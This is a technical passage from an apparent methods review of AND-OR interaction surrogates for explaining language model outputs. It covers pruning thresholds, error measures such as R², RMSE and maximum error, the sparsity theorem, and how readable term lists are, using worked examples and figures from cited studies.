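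The next decision is where to set the threshold for keeping terms. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* keeps terms above 5% of the largest weight in some experiments and a fixed number, such as the top 50, in others. A relative threshold rises with the largest term, so one dominant phrase can exclude moderate effects. A fixed number stays the same whether the last term kept is large or negligible. In their method description, Chen and colleagues specify only "a small threshold", which is too vague to reproduce the list.

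Thresholds can also make two descriptions give different outputs where they previously gave the same one. A 5% threshold keeps every term in both "green hand" descriptions, and both still return exactly 1 on the full prompt. At 15%, the first description loses "green" but keeps "hand" and the pair, so it returns 0.5. The second keeps only the pair and returns 0.

An AND term and an OR term on a single word are equivalent, so a weight of 1 on "hand" can be split into two weights of 0.5 without making the fit worse. Both halves may then fall below a threshold that the whole weight would pass. Adding the halves before applying the threshold avoids this.

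### What to disclose

Anyone publishing a surrogate should list the input variables, explain how they were chosen, and print the full prompt so that readers can see which parts were not treated as variables. If the variables were chosen at random, a second draw would show how much the results depend on the choice. The report should also give the threshold's numerical value and the number of terms it kept. For the penalty, it should state whether the fit covered one model or several, whether it allowed corrections to the scores, and how large those corrections could be.

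To test whether the choice of terms is stable, the analyst should repeat the fit from several random starting points and report the final penalties and the share of kept terms that recur, alongside the share expected by chance. A more informative check is to find the smallest and largest weight that each term can take without raising the penalty above its minimum. This is a standard optimisation problem (a linear programme) and needs no further runs of the language model. For "green hand", the AND weight on the pair ranges from 3.5 to 4, the weight on "hand" from 0.5 to 1, and the weight on "green" from 0 to 0.5. The AND term and "hand" therefore appear in every minimum-penalty description of the scores, but "green" can be left out.

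## How is the match measured on a single input?

A surrogate that keeps every term matches the model by construction. Once some terms are gone it can miss, and the matching error says by how much on a masked state T:

e(T) = φ(T) − v(T)

Ten input variables give 1,024 matching errors for a single prompt. Researchers condense them into a plot or a few numbers, and different summaries can rank the same surrogates in different orders. The "green hand" scores (−4, −3.5, −3 and 1) are enough to show this. Take three surrogates:

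- Shapley weights: a bias of −4, plus 2.25 for "green" and 2.75 for "hand". Shapley values share out joint effects equally, so each word gets half of the pair's 3.5.
- Best additive fit: the same two word weights with a bias of −4.875, which gives the smallest squared error possible without a joint term.
- Two-term surrogate: a bias of −3.75, plus 0.75 for "hand" and 3.75 for the pair, as the noise-removal step produced.

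| Surrogate | Error, neither | Error, "green" | Error, "hand" | Error, both | RMSE | Maximum error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley weights | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.24 | 1.75 | 0.61 |
| Best additive fit | −0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| Two-term | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

The Shapley weights are exactly right on the full prompt, yet they come last on all three measures that cover every state.

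### The error on the full prompt

The full prompt is the text the user wants explained, so any report should give its error first. Every term is on for the full prompt, so if the weights come straight from the exact formulas, the error is minus the sum of the dropped weights. A hundred dropped weights of 0.03 are each small, but together they lower the surrogate's output by 3. Dropped weights of opposite signs cancel, so the error on the full prompt can also be small by chance.

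Changing the bias can make any surrogate match the output on this one state, so a good match here can mean little. In *SPEX*, a paper on finding joint effects in long prompts, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) tested SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values, which are meant to add up to the full prompt's output. On film reviews of 8 to 15 words, SHAP's average R² over masked copies was 0.62, against 0.83 for LIME. On reviews of more than a thousand words, it fell to −17.31, far worse than guessing the same score every time. Estimating so many values from a limited sample probably explains part of that drop, but it can hardly explain the gap between SHAP and LIME on the short reviews.

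Ren and colleagues build the full-prompt error into a ratio of "explained" effects:

R_Ω = Σ|w| / (Σ|w| + |Δ|)

In the ratio Σ|w| / (Σ|w| + |Δ|), the sum runs over the weights w that the surrogate keeps, and Δ is the model's full-prompt score minus the surrogate's. Large weights that cancel each other inflate this ratio. Suppose the model's score is 6, the bias is 0, and the surrogate keeps weights of 20 and −18. The surrogate returns 2, so it misses by 4, but the ratio is 38/42, or 0.90. A surrogate with a single weight of 2 returns the same output and has a ratio of 0.33. The plain error |Δ| is 4 in both cases, and it is easier to interpret and harder to distort than the ratio.

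### Root mean squared error and maximum error

The root mean squared error (RMSE) covers all the masked states:

RMSE = √( Σ e(T)² / 2^n )

The root-mean-square error is in the same units as the score. Because it squares the errors, one error of 3 counts as much as nine errors of 1. The "unfaith" measure of Ren and colleagues is a sum rather than an average, so it tends to double with each extra input variable. They use the average in their experiments.

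Even the average is hard to compare across tasks. For five-layer networks, Ren and colleagues report a mean squared error for Shapley values of 125.5 on television news data and about 11,000 on bike-sharing data. These errors probably differ so much because the outputs have different scales. Their own surrogate's error on census data was about 10⁻¹¹, which is rounding error, because the theorem guarantees an exact match.

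The maximum error is the largest absolute value of e(T) over all states. Lou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both state the match in this form, as a guarantee that |φ(T) − v(T)| stays below a small number ε on every masked state. It is the strictest of the measures because a single large error breaks the guarantee. However, it doesn't show how common large errors are, and the largest may occur on a nearly fully masked input that no user would ever send.

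The guarantee also needs a value for ε. Zhang and colleagues suggest their 1% noise cap, but this works only if the surrogate keeps every term. After pruning, the guaranteed bound is the cap plus the sum of the absolute values of the discarded weights. Discarding hundreds of small weights may make that bound too loose to be useful, in which case ε has to be the measured maximum error.

### R² over masked states

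R² compares the squared errors with how much the model's scores vary:

R² = 1 − Σ e(T)² / Σ (v(T) − v̄)²

Both sums run over the masked states, and v̄ is the model's average score on them. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1. A surrogate that always predicts v̄ has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R², with no lower limit. Kang and colleagues call this measure "faithfulness", as do Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in *ProxySPEX*, a follow-up that needs fewer runs of the model.

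R² has no units, so it can be compared across prompts and tasks. It detects a surrogate that gets the broad pattern wrong. But it weights every masked state equally, and most masked states are very different from the full prompt. With ten words, 672 of the 1,024 states keep four, five or six of them. Only one state is the full prompt, so a surrogate can get the full prompt wrong with little effect on R².

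### A missing five-word term

Suppose a surrogate of a ten-word prompt is perfect except that it lacks one AND term, with a weight of 3 on five of the words. All five words are present in 1 of every 32 masked states. On those states the error is −3, and on the rest it is 0. The mean squared error is therefore 9/32, or about 0.28. If the model's scores have a variance of 10,

R² = 1 − 0.28/10 ≈ 0.97

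The surrogate's score is too low by 3 on the full prompt, which contains all five words and is the one input the user asked about. This error occurs even though most readers would consider 0.97 an excellent match. If the model gives the output token a probability of 0.95 on the full prompt, its score is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The surrogate returns 2.94 − 3 = −0.06, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.49.

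Sorting the errors by the number of words kept exposes the fault at once:

| Words kept | Masked states | States with an error of −3 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 386 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 252 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 210 | 5 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 120 | 10 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 45 | 10 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |

A missing AND term of weight w on k words adds w²/2^k to the mean squared error if nothing else is wrong. Each extra word in the term halves this added error. R² therefore falls very little when the surrogate misses terms on many words, though all of these terms are on when the prompt is complete.

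By contrast, an OR term on five words is on in 31 of every 32 states, so omitting one with a weight of 3 produces an error of −3 in almost all of them.

| Missing term | Full-prompt error | Maximum error | Mean error | Standard deviation of errors | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, five words | −3 | 3 | −0.09 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| OR, five words | −3 | 3 | −2.91 | 0.52 | 2.95 | 0.13 |

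The full-prompt error and the maximum error are the same in both cases, while R² is very different. Yet the OR fault is easier to repair, because raising the bias by 3 fixes it on every state where at least one of the five words is present, including the full prompt. The same change to the surrogate without the AND term would fix one state in 32 and introduce an error on the other 31. So neither the full-prompt error nor R² can replace the other.

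### Normalised errors and histograms

Zhang and colleagues divide each error by the distance between the model's scores on the full prompt and on the fully masked one:

normalised error = (φ(T) − v(T)) / |v(N) − v(∅)|

The results are plotted as a histogram, which shows when a surrogate is consistently too high or too low, because the whole histogram then sits to one side of zero. For the two-term "green hand" surrogate, the gap is 5, so dividing its errors of 0.25 by the gap gives 0.05.

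The normalised error can exaggerate a small mismatch when the gap is small. Suppose "superb" raises a film review's score by 4 and "tedious" lowers it by 3.9. The scores for the full and fully masked reviews then differ by only 0.1, although the model responds strongly to both words. An error of 0.2, which can change a probability by at most five percentage points, becomes a normalised error of 2. For a fixed error, the normalised error grows without limit as the gap shrinks, and it is undefined when the gap is zero. A large gap can make a substantial error look small. If the two scores are 20 apart, a normalised error of 0.05 is an error of 1, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.73.

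Dividing the RMSE by the standard deviation of the scores across masked states is safer, because that standard deviation is zero only if the model gives every state the same score. The result equals √(1 − R²), so reporting R² already provides the same information. The raw errors belong next to any normalised ones.

A histogram also doesn't show which masked state produced each error. In the five-word AND example, 992 of the 1,024 errors are exactly zero and the other 32 form a small bar off to one side. That bar includes the error for the full prompt, but a reader couldn't tell this from the plot. Zhang and colleagues describe their histograms as highly concentrated around zero, but they give no widths and pool the states of several prompts.

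Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues use another kind of normalisation in their removal test. They use the surrogate to choose the r input variables whose removal should change the output most, mask those variables, and run the model. The result is the change in the model's output divided by the size of its output on the full prompt. With a log-odds score, that divisor is zero whenever the probability is 0.5. The test is useful for checking whether a surrogate finds influential variables, but it doesn't check whether the surrogate's scores match the model's, because doubling all the surrogate's weights would change neither the chosen variables nor the result.

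### Plots of sorted scores

The most common evidence of a match is a plot. The researcher sorts the masked states by the model's score, draws those scores as a curve, and marks the surrogate's output for each state at the same position. A surrogate that flattens the extremes is easy to recognise because its points lie below the curve at the high end and above it at the low end.

Sorting almost any large set of numbers produces a smooth-looking curve, so the smoothness of the model's curve isn't evidence of anything. The horizontal axis shows only rank, so a reader can't find the full prompt or tell which words were present when the surrogate missed. With 1,024 points in a small figure, neighbouring points can hide a few dozen misses. Lou and colleagues state their match as a bound on the maximum error but support it with plots of this kind. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity* also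 calls its matching error "minimal" based on such a plot, without giving a number.

Pooling several prompts in one plot makes the match look even closer. Suppose one prompt's scores lie around −10 and another's around 10, each with a standard deviation of 2. A surrogate that returned −10 for every state of the first prompt and 10 for every state of the second would account for 96% of the pooled variation without capturing the effect of any word. Zhang and colleagues pool prompts this way in their sorted plots, so some of the agreement may only reflect differences between prompts.

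Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, add a shaded band to the plot to show the typical error at each point. They describe it as the RMSE over about 50 neighbouring states in the sorted order, and print this formula:

error_i = √( Σ (Δv_i − μ_i)² / (2t + 1) ), for j = i − t, …, i + t

Δv_i is the matching error of the i-th state, with the sign reversed. The paper never defines μ_i. If it is the average error in the window, the formula gives a standard deviation, and a surrogate that was 2 too high on every state would have a band of zero width. The missing five-word OR term shows how much error this could hide, since its errors have an RMSE of 2.95 but a standard deviation of 0.52. If μ_i is zero, the formula gives an ordinary RMSE, which does count a constant error. The surrounding text uses both "standard deviation" and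 "root mean squared error" for this quantity, so it doesn't show which is meant.

A second oddity in the formula is that the sum runs over j, but everything inside it has the index i. Read literally, it adds up identical terms and reduces to |Δv_i − μ_i|, so Δv_i is presumably a misprint for Δv_j. Even the corrected version smooths out isolated failures, since a single error of 3 among 51 states contributes an RMSE of only 0.42.

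### Probabilities and predicted tokens

An error in log-odds means more to most readers as a change in probability. For a single output token, the conversion is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

The same error in the score can change the probability a lot or very little. A drop of 3 in the score takes a probability of 0.95 to 0.49, but if the score starts at 10, the same drop only takes the probability from 0.99995 to 0.9991. Reporting both the score and the probability helps readers avoid underestimating the first error or overestimating the second.

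If the score for an output of several tokens is a sum of log-odds over the tokens, no formula can recover the probability of the whole output from it. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same summed score as two at 0.5, but a joint probability of 0.09 instead of 0.25. The score that Wang and colleagues use can be converted to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and raising that mean to the power of the number of tokens gives the probability of the full output. This conversion magnifies small errors. For ten tokens, an error of 0.2 in the score that lowers the geometric mean from 0.90 to 0.88 lowers the probability of the output from 35% to 28%.

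Agreement on the predicted token, the kind of fidelity that Craven and Shavlik measured, is a coarser test. The model predicts the token with the highest probability, so the analyst has to build a surrogate for each serious competitor too and compare their outputs, unless one token has a probability above 0.5 and must therefore be the top choice. In the five-word example, the model's 0.95 is enough to identify its top choice, but the surrogate's 0.49 is slightly too low to do so without checking the competitors.

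Agreement detects errors that would change the answer, which is often what a user cares about, but it misses all other errors. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for the same token count as agreement, while 0.49 and 0.51 may not. Agreement also depends on how often the model's prediction changes across masked states. If the model predicts the same token on 90% of them, a rule that always predicts that token agrees with the model 90% of the time.

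### Averages over several prompts

The average is a poor way to summarise R² across many prompts. If nineteen prompts have an R² of 0.99 and one has an R² of 0, the average is 0.94, which hides the failure from someone whose own prompt resembles the failed one. One very low score can also hide many good ones, because R² has a maximum of 1 but no minimum. Nineteen prompts at 0.95 and one at −20 average about −0.1.

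Kang and colleagues report averages for groups of 20 film reviews. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, one method of scoring joint effects (the Shapley-Taylor index with terms of up to three words) has an average R² of −710.85. At least one review must have scored that low or lower, but we can't tell from the average whether the other nineteen scored well or badly. The median, the worst value and the share of prompts below a stated level would be far more informative, and a plot with one point per prompt would be better still.

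### A checking procedure

The faults of the different measures suggest an order in which to use them on a single prompt.

1. Fix the score, the input variables and the blank before looking at any errors, and decide how large an error would be acceptable. A tolerance that suits a score summed over ten tokens is far too loose for a geometric-mean score.
2. Record the error on the full prompt, with its sign. Use the model's original score, even if the fit allowed corrections for noise.
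3. Calculate R² and the maximum error over all the masked states, and write down which words were present in the worst one.
4. Group the errors by the number of words kept, and give the mean error and the RMSE for each group. The mean reveals a constant offset, and the RMSE reveals trouble that builds up as the prompt becomes more complete.
5. For a single-token output, convert the full-prompt score and the worst error to probabilities.
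6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a constant, for an additive surrogate with one weight per word, and for the whole fitting procedure applied to shuffled scores.

These figures measure how well the surrogate summarizes the scores it was built from. Testing it on new scores requires held-out masks, which become essential for long prompts.

The constant baseline predicts the model's average score over the masked states for every state. Its R² is 0 by definition, and its RMSE is the standard deviation of the scores. If that standard deviation is tiny, the words hardly affect the output, and a small RMSE doesn't show that a surrogate matches the model well.

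An additive surrogate can fit well even when words have joint effects. It reproduces two-thirds of the variation due to a two-word AND term, the simplest joint effect, which is why it reaches an R² of 0.80 on "green hand". For a five-word AND term, the share falls to about 16%. The fit also depends on the task. Kang and colleagues found that LIME's additive formulas had an average R² of 0.83 on film reviews of 8 to 15 words, but only 0.38 on question-answering prompts of 8 to 15 sentences. An AND-OR surrogate with an R² of 0.85 would have been only slightly better than LIME on the reviews, but much better on the prompts.

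The additive weights must be fitted to the model's scores on masked inputs, or the additive baseline will be too easy to beat. Butler and colleagues fit them with the lasso instead of using SHAP, whose R² can be negative. Ren and colleagues compare their surrogate with Shapley values and other attribution scores. None of these are designed to reproduce the model's output on masked inputs, so outperforming them is weak evidence of a close match.

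For the shuffled baseline, the analyst randomly reassigns the model's scores among the masked states, then repeats the whole procedure, including the search for the AND and OR parts and the selection of the same number of terms. The full-prompt and all-masked scores should stay in place so that the noise cap and the normalised errors keep the same scale. Shuffling destroys any connection between words and scores, so the remaining R² measures how well the procedure can fit scores that have no structure. A few dozen shuffles give a range, and an R² inside that range is no evidence that the surrogate has captured any real structure. An R² above the range shows only that the words matter in some way. To show that joint terms are needed, the surrogate must also clearly outperform the additive surrogate.

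## How much accuracy is lost when terms are dropped?

Pruning shortens a list of about two thousand terms to one that a person can read. The accuracy lost depends on the signs of the dropped weights as well as their sizes.

### The error formula

A complete surrogate makes no errors, so after pruning, the error on a masked state T comes only from the deleted terms that would have been on:

e(T) = φ(T) − v(T) = −Σ A(S) − Σ O(S)

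The first sum runs over the dropped AND terms with S ⊆ T, and the second over the dropped OR terms with S ∩ T ≠ ∅. If the fit also corrected the scores for noise, the correction ε(T) also appears on the right-hand side. In the "green hand" example, dropping the weight of 0.5 on "green" causes an error of −0.5 on the two states that contain "green" and no error on the other two.

The number of terms that are on grows very differently for the two kinds. With ten words:

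| Words kept | AND terms on | OR terms on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 512 |
| 3 | 7 | 896 |
| 5 | 31 | 992 |
| 8 | 255 | 1,020 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

A single word switches on half of all OR terms, so dropping OR terms causes errors almost everywhere. Most AND terms stay off until the prompt is nearly complete.

The error can't exceed the sum of the dropped weights' absolute values, and it reaches that limit only if they all have the same sign. If the signs were independent coin flips, the typical error would be the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For 2,000 dropped weights of 0.005 each, the limit is 10, while the typical error with random signs would be about 0.22.

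Keeping more terms can make the surrogate less accurate, because the errors from dropped terms can cancel each other. Suppose the only dropped weights are 1 and −0.9. The surrogate's output on the full prompt is then too low by 0.1. If the analyst restores the term with weight 1, the output becomes too high by 0.9.

Choosing terms by the size of their weights also ignores how often they are on. Suppose an AND term and an OR term cover the same five words, with weights of 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 keeps the AND term and drops the OR term. Five-word AND terms are rarely on and five-word OR terms almost always are, so dropping the OR term adds more than three times as much to the mean squared error as dropping the AND term would. On the full prompt, where both terms are on, dropping the AND term would change the surrogate's score three times as much as dropping the OR term.

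### Fifty terms out of 2,048

Chen and colleagues give figures that let us calculate the limit for two legal models. In one of their cases, Andy insults Bob, they fight, and Andy's punch puts Bob in a coma. For the offence, SaulLM-7B-Instruct outputs assault, and BAI-Law-13B, a Chinese model, outputs "Intentional Injury". With ten phrases as input variables, there are 2,048 terms, counting the two empty sets as the researchers do.

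| | SaulLM-7B-Instruct | BAI-Law-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 50 terms | 28 AND, 22 OR | 12 AND, 38 OR |
| Their average absolute weight | 0.078 | 0.048 |
| Their total | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Average absolute weight of the other 1,998 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Their total | about 10 | about 8 |
| Coin-flip error on the full prompt | at least 0.22 | at least 0.18 |

In both models, the small terms add up to more than the large ones. The averages are rounded, so SaulLM's total for the small terms could be anywhere from 9 to 11, but even 9 is more than twice the total for the 50 terms a reader would see.

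The largest SaulLM weight reported is 0.79, for "threw a punch". An OR term on "fight chaotically" and "threw a punch" adds 0.39, and "dissatisfaction" adds 0.30. An AND term on "threw a punch" and "fall into a coma" adds 0.17, and "anger" adds 0.07. These five terms account for 44% of the total for the top 50, so the other 45 average less than 0.05 each.

The 50-term surrogate may still be accurate, because 10 is the largest possible error and the actual error depends on how much the positive and negative dropped terms cancel. For a one-token answer, an error of 10 would move a probability from 0.5 to nearly 0 or 1, whereas an error of 0.22 would move it by about five percentage points. About 98% of the dropped weight would have to cancel to bring the error down to 0.2. Chen and colleagues found that, among the terms they kept, more than 60% of the weight cancelled for most combinations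 of model and data set, but only 30% did for SaulLM on one data set. If 60% of the dropped weight cancelled, the error would still be 4.

The analyst can find the omitted terms' combined contribution to the full-prompt score by adding up their 1,998 weights with their signs, which needs no further runs of the model. A published list could include this sum in a final line for "all other terms", so that the entries and the bias add up to the model's score on the full prompt. The line should also give the sum of the weights' absolute values, because a small remainder from weights whose absolute values total 10 may not stay small when someone masks a few words.

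### Refitting the terms that remain

Leaving the kept weights unchanged loses more accuracy than necessary. Suppose we explain "green hand" with a single term, the AND term on both words. We can keep its original weight of 3.5 and the original bias of −4, or refit both by least squares, which gives a weight of 4.5 and a bias of −3.5.

| Words present | Model's score | Original weight | Refitted weight |
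|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −4 | −4 | −3.5 |
| "green" only | −3.5 | −4 | −3.5 |
| "hand" only | −3 | −4 | −3.5 |
| both | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Refitting raises R² from 0.78 to 0.97 with the same number of terms. On the full prompt, the probability of "beginner" goes from 38% to the correct 73%.

The refitted weight has a different meaning, however. The original 3.5 was only the joint effect of "green" and "hand", while the 4.5 also includes some of their separate effects. In general, a refitted weight depends on which other terms the analyst kept. A report should therefore say whether its weights come from the exact formula or from a later fit.

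### The sparsity theorem

The main theoretical argument for pruning is in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. Its theorem limits how many AND terms can have large weights. Let g(m) be the average of v(T) − v(∅) over all states with m words kept, so that g measures how far the score has risen above its all-masked level. In exact form, its three assumptions are:

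1. No AND term on more than M words has any weight.
2. g(m) never falls as m increases.
3. For every m′ ≤ m, g(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p × g(m), where p is a positive constant.

Under the third assumption, keeping half the words must preserve at least half the average rise when p = 1 and at least a quarter when p = 2. Larger values of p allow a larger loss. In the "green hand" example, g(1) is 0.75 and g(2) is 5. Keeping one word out of two preserves only 15% of the rise, so p has to be at least 2.7.

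When m′ = 1 and m = n, the full prompt can raise the score by at most n^p times the average effect of a single word. The paper uses this bound to show that the sum of the AND weights of any one order k grows roughly as n^(p + δ), where δ is a correction that the paper also bounds.

This limits the sum of the weights, and going from there to the number of large ones takes another step. Let η be the share of the total absolute weight at order k that survives cancellation. Dividing the size of the sum by η gives the total absolute weight. Every term at or above a threshold τ uses up at least τ of that total, so

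number of large terms of order k ≤ |Σ A(S)| / (η τ)

Suppose the weights of order five add up to 2, with η = 0.25 and τ = 0.2. Their absolute values then total 8, so at most 40 of the 252 possible terms can be large. If η is only 0.02, the absolute values total 100 and the limit is 500, which is more than the number of possible terms and so doesn't rule any out. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is much higher when the weights almost completely cancel.

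The theorem is most informative about how its bound grows with the number of words. Going from 10 words to 20 multiplies the number of possible AND terms by about a thousand. With p = 1.5 and δ close to zero, the bound grows by a factor of about 2.8 if τ, η and the average effect of one word stay the same.

### Tests on three early language models

The researchers tested the theorem on OPT-1.3B (2022), LLaMA-7B (2023) and Aquila-7B (2023). These models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the results are of historical interest. Each model predicted the next word after a passage from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with ten words as input variables. The researchers counted a term as large if its weight was at least 5% of the largest weight. This cut-off follows Li and Zhang, who had found about 20 to 80 large terms per input in their small non-language networks.

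| Model | Passages meeting assumption 2 | Average number of large AND terms | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 184 |

About 3% to 5% of the 1,024 possible terms were large. The estimated values of p were around 0.9 to 1.5. Passages that broke the second assumption had more large terms, between 43 and 80 on average, but this was still less than 8% of the possible terms. The number of large terms varied widely between passages. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52, nearly twice the mean, which suggests that a minority of passages had very many large terms.

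Several of the researchers' choices made short lists more likely. They discarded passages where the model predicted a word such as "the", and those where the ten words together raised the score by less than a threshold of 1 to 3, depending on the model. They also allowed noise corrections of up to 4% of the gap between the full-prompt and all-masked scores. But they counted only AND terms, which tends to lengthen the list where words are redundant. They set M to 9, so with ten words the first assumption excluded only one term.

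The bound is also less of a prediction than it appears, because an analyst can calculate it only after extracting the weights. The theorem gives an exact expression for the sum of the weights at each order, and dividing this by η and τ gives the total absolute weight at that order divided by τ. If the researchers evaluated the formula exactly, LLaMA-7B's bound of 293 means that its absolute weights added up to about 15 times the largest one.

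### Why few large terms can leave a large error

The number of large terms doesn't usefully limit the sum of the small ones. For LLaMA-7B, the 51 large terms must total at least 3.5 times the largest weight, since one of them is the largest and each of the others is at least 5% of it. That leaves up to 11 times the largest weight for the roughly 970 small terms. The theorem therefore allows the dropped terms to total far more than any single term in the explanation.

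How much the small terms matter depends on how fast the weights shrink. Suppose they fall by a constant percentage from each rank to the next and reach 5% of the largest after 50 terms. The first 50 terms then total about 16 times the largest weight, and all the rest total 0.9 times the largest weight, so dropping the rest can't cause a serious error. In the SaulLM assault case, however, the terms after the first 50 total more than twice as much as the first 50. Plots of the two lists could look much alike, since both have a few large weights followed by many small ones.

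In an appendix, the researchers defend their threshold by arguing that most terms below it have a weight of exactly zero. They reason that if a network doesn't respond to a particular combination of words, the scores in the alternating sum should cancel completely, and a tiny non-zero remainder would be an unlikely coincidence. But a language model computes its score from continuous quantities, and masking one word usually changes slightly how it responds to the others, so we should expect small remainders. The paper's main text also describes the strengths below the threshold as falling roughly exponentially, which is hard to reconcile with exact zeros, and those terms averaged 0.005 for SaulLM.

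### Cases where the weights do not thin out

The paper also lists kinds of score for which the theorem's assumptions fail. One is random noise, but the others follow simple rules and the surrogate still needs a great many terms to reproduce them.

Parity is the extreme case, in which the score is 1 when an odd number of words is present and −1 when the number is even. The AND weight of a set of k words then has magnitude 2^k and is positive for odd k and negative for even k. With ten words, the largest term has a weight of −1,024, although the score is always 1 or −1. A cut-off at 5% of the largest weight keeps all 386 terms on six or more words, but the pruned surrogate returns −5,505 on the full prompt instead of the correct −1. The complete surrogate is accurate only because its large positive and negative weights cancel exactly, and pruning removes some of the terms needed for that cancellation.

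The researchers trained a small network to judge whether a string of ten binary digits contained an odd number of 1s. It got all 1,000 training examples right, and p was between about 9.9 and 19.7. At p = 10, the third assumption allows the average rise to be 1,000 times smaller when half the digits are missing, so it hardly restricts anything. Ordinary next-word prediction rarely depends on parity, but users ask language models to count things and check whether totals match.

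Periodic scores behave similarly. If the score is the sine of an angle and each word adds a quarter turn to that angle, the ten-word AND term has a weight of −32, although the score again stays between −1 and 1.

A long OR relation is easier to handle. The researchers give the example of a network that recognises sky if any one of many patches is blue. An OR relation of weight w on ten variables needs only one OR term, but writing it with AND terms alone takes 1,023 terms, each of size w and with alternating signs.

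Even with OR terms, though, some simple rules take many terms to express. For the rule "at least five of these ten clues are present", a surrogate needs 638 terms if it uses only AND, or 386 if it uses only OR. A long list of weights can therefore mean that the model's behaviour is complicated, or that AND and OR are poorly suited to describing it.

An analyst can check the second and third assumptions on any prompt by averaging the scores for each number of words kept. With ten words, the scores are already in the table, and for longer prompts the researchers suggest sampling a few states of each size. A prompt that fails the check may still have a short list, as many passages in the tests did, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

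### How many terms can a reader use?

Fifty terms is far fewer than 2,048 but still a lot for a person to keep track of. The experiments on how much people can follow used other forms of explanation, so they are only a rough guide here.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people sets of if-then rules about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect it. As the sets grew from two rules to ten, each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and people rated the longer sets as harder to use. Accuracy showed no clear trend, possibly because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. Each new concept that combined several conditions added more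 time than an extra rule did, about six seconds.

An AND-OR surrogate takes more work to read than these rule sets did. Someone using a rule set can look for the line that applies, but the surrogate's output is the sum of every term that is on, so the reader has to check each condition and then add up positive and negative decimals.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested separately how well people predict a neural network's classification and how well they find a change that would reverse it. The 340 participants judged wines or mushrooms from six attributes, with the help of linear weights, a decision tree or both. Weights helped more with the wines, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped more with the mushrooms. Participants found the tree's rules harder to recall than the weights. They were also worse at finding a change that would reverse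 a classification than at predicting one, and Lage and colleagues likewise found that questions about changes were the hardest. This matters for surrogates because users often want to know which word to change to get a different output.

A shorter surrogate isn't always better. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), a review of research on rules, describes the evidence on size and interpretability as limited and conflicting. Some studies found smaller models easier to understand, and one proposed a level of complexity beyond which a model loses its practical value. In another, very short explanations clashed with experts' experience. A surrogate that attributes an assault verdict to a single phrase might likewise clash with a lawyer's experience.

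These studies don't establish a maximum number of terms. The longest set that Lage and colleagues tried had ten rules, so a list of about ten terms is at least close to something people have managed to use, while a list of 50 is much longer. Chen and colleagues report that only about 0.5% of terms had noticeable effects in their legal models, which would be about ten of 2,048. Keeping ten terms instead of 50 would mean dropping 40 more.

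The number of variables in each term matters as much as the number of terms. A reader can judge whether a joint effect of "threw a punch" and "fall into a coma" makes sense, but few people could judge a joint effect of seven phrases. An analyst could allow only terms on one or two variables. With ten variables, this leaves at most 100 distinct terms, once the AND and OR terms on single variables are merged. The error then includes every effect that involves three or more variables.

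### Using phrases as input variables

Treating a phrase as one variable shortens the list of terms without pruning anything. If "green hand" is a single variable, the surrogate needs only a bias of −4 and one weight of 5, the sum of the three earlier weights (0.5 + 1 + 3.5). More generally, the AND weight of a set of phrases is the sum of the word-level AND weights that use at least one word from every phrase in the set and no words from outside it. Small effects within a phrase are kept as part of its weight. Joining ten words into five two-word phrases cuts the number of terms from 2,046 to 62.

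The surrogate with one phrase has no error because it leaves out the states with only "green" or only "hand". It therefore can't represent the fact that "hand" alone raises the score by 1. An analyst shouldn't compare the R² of a phrase surrogate directly with that of a word surrogate, since the two cover different sets of masked states. A fairer test scores both on the states they share, where every phrase is either fully present or fully masked.

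Coarser variables don't seem to disrupt the pattern of a few large weights, although the evidence comes from images. In the sparsity paper's experiments with handwritten digits, enlarging the image patches from 3 × 3 pixels to 7 × 7 made no clear difference.

### Length and accuracy in a clinical audit

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) shows how much accuracy extra terms can add. Liu and Yang trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then asked GPT-6 Astra to describe each one using only its predictions. GPT-6 Astra wrote a surrogate for the log-odds with linear terms, terms that begin at a cut-off value, and products of two inputs. For comparison, Liu and Yang fitted a shorter, mostly additive formula themselves. They tested both on the records of patients who had entered the trial later.

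| | GPT-6 Astra's surrogates | Researchers' surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of terms | 128 (median) | 42 |
| Mean R² | 0.976 | 0.959 |
| Mean absolute error in log-odds | 0.126 | 0.186 |
| Mean R², neural networks only | 0.941 | 0.925 |

Tripling the number of terms reduced the unexplained variation from 4.1% to 2.4% and the typical error near a probability of 0.5 from about 4.6 to 3.1 percentage points. Most readers would find that too small an improvement to justify 86 more terms, but someone looking for a fault that affects a small group of patients might not. Liu and Yang point out that a clinician can't take in the longer description at a glance.

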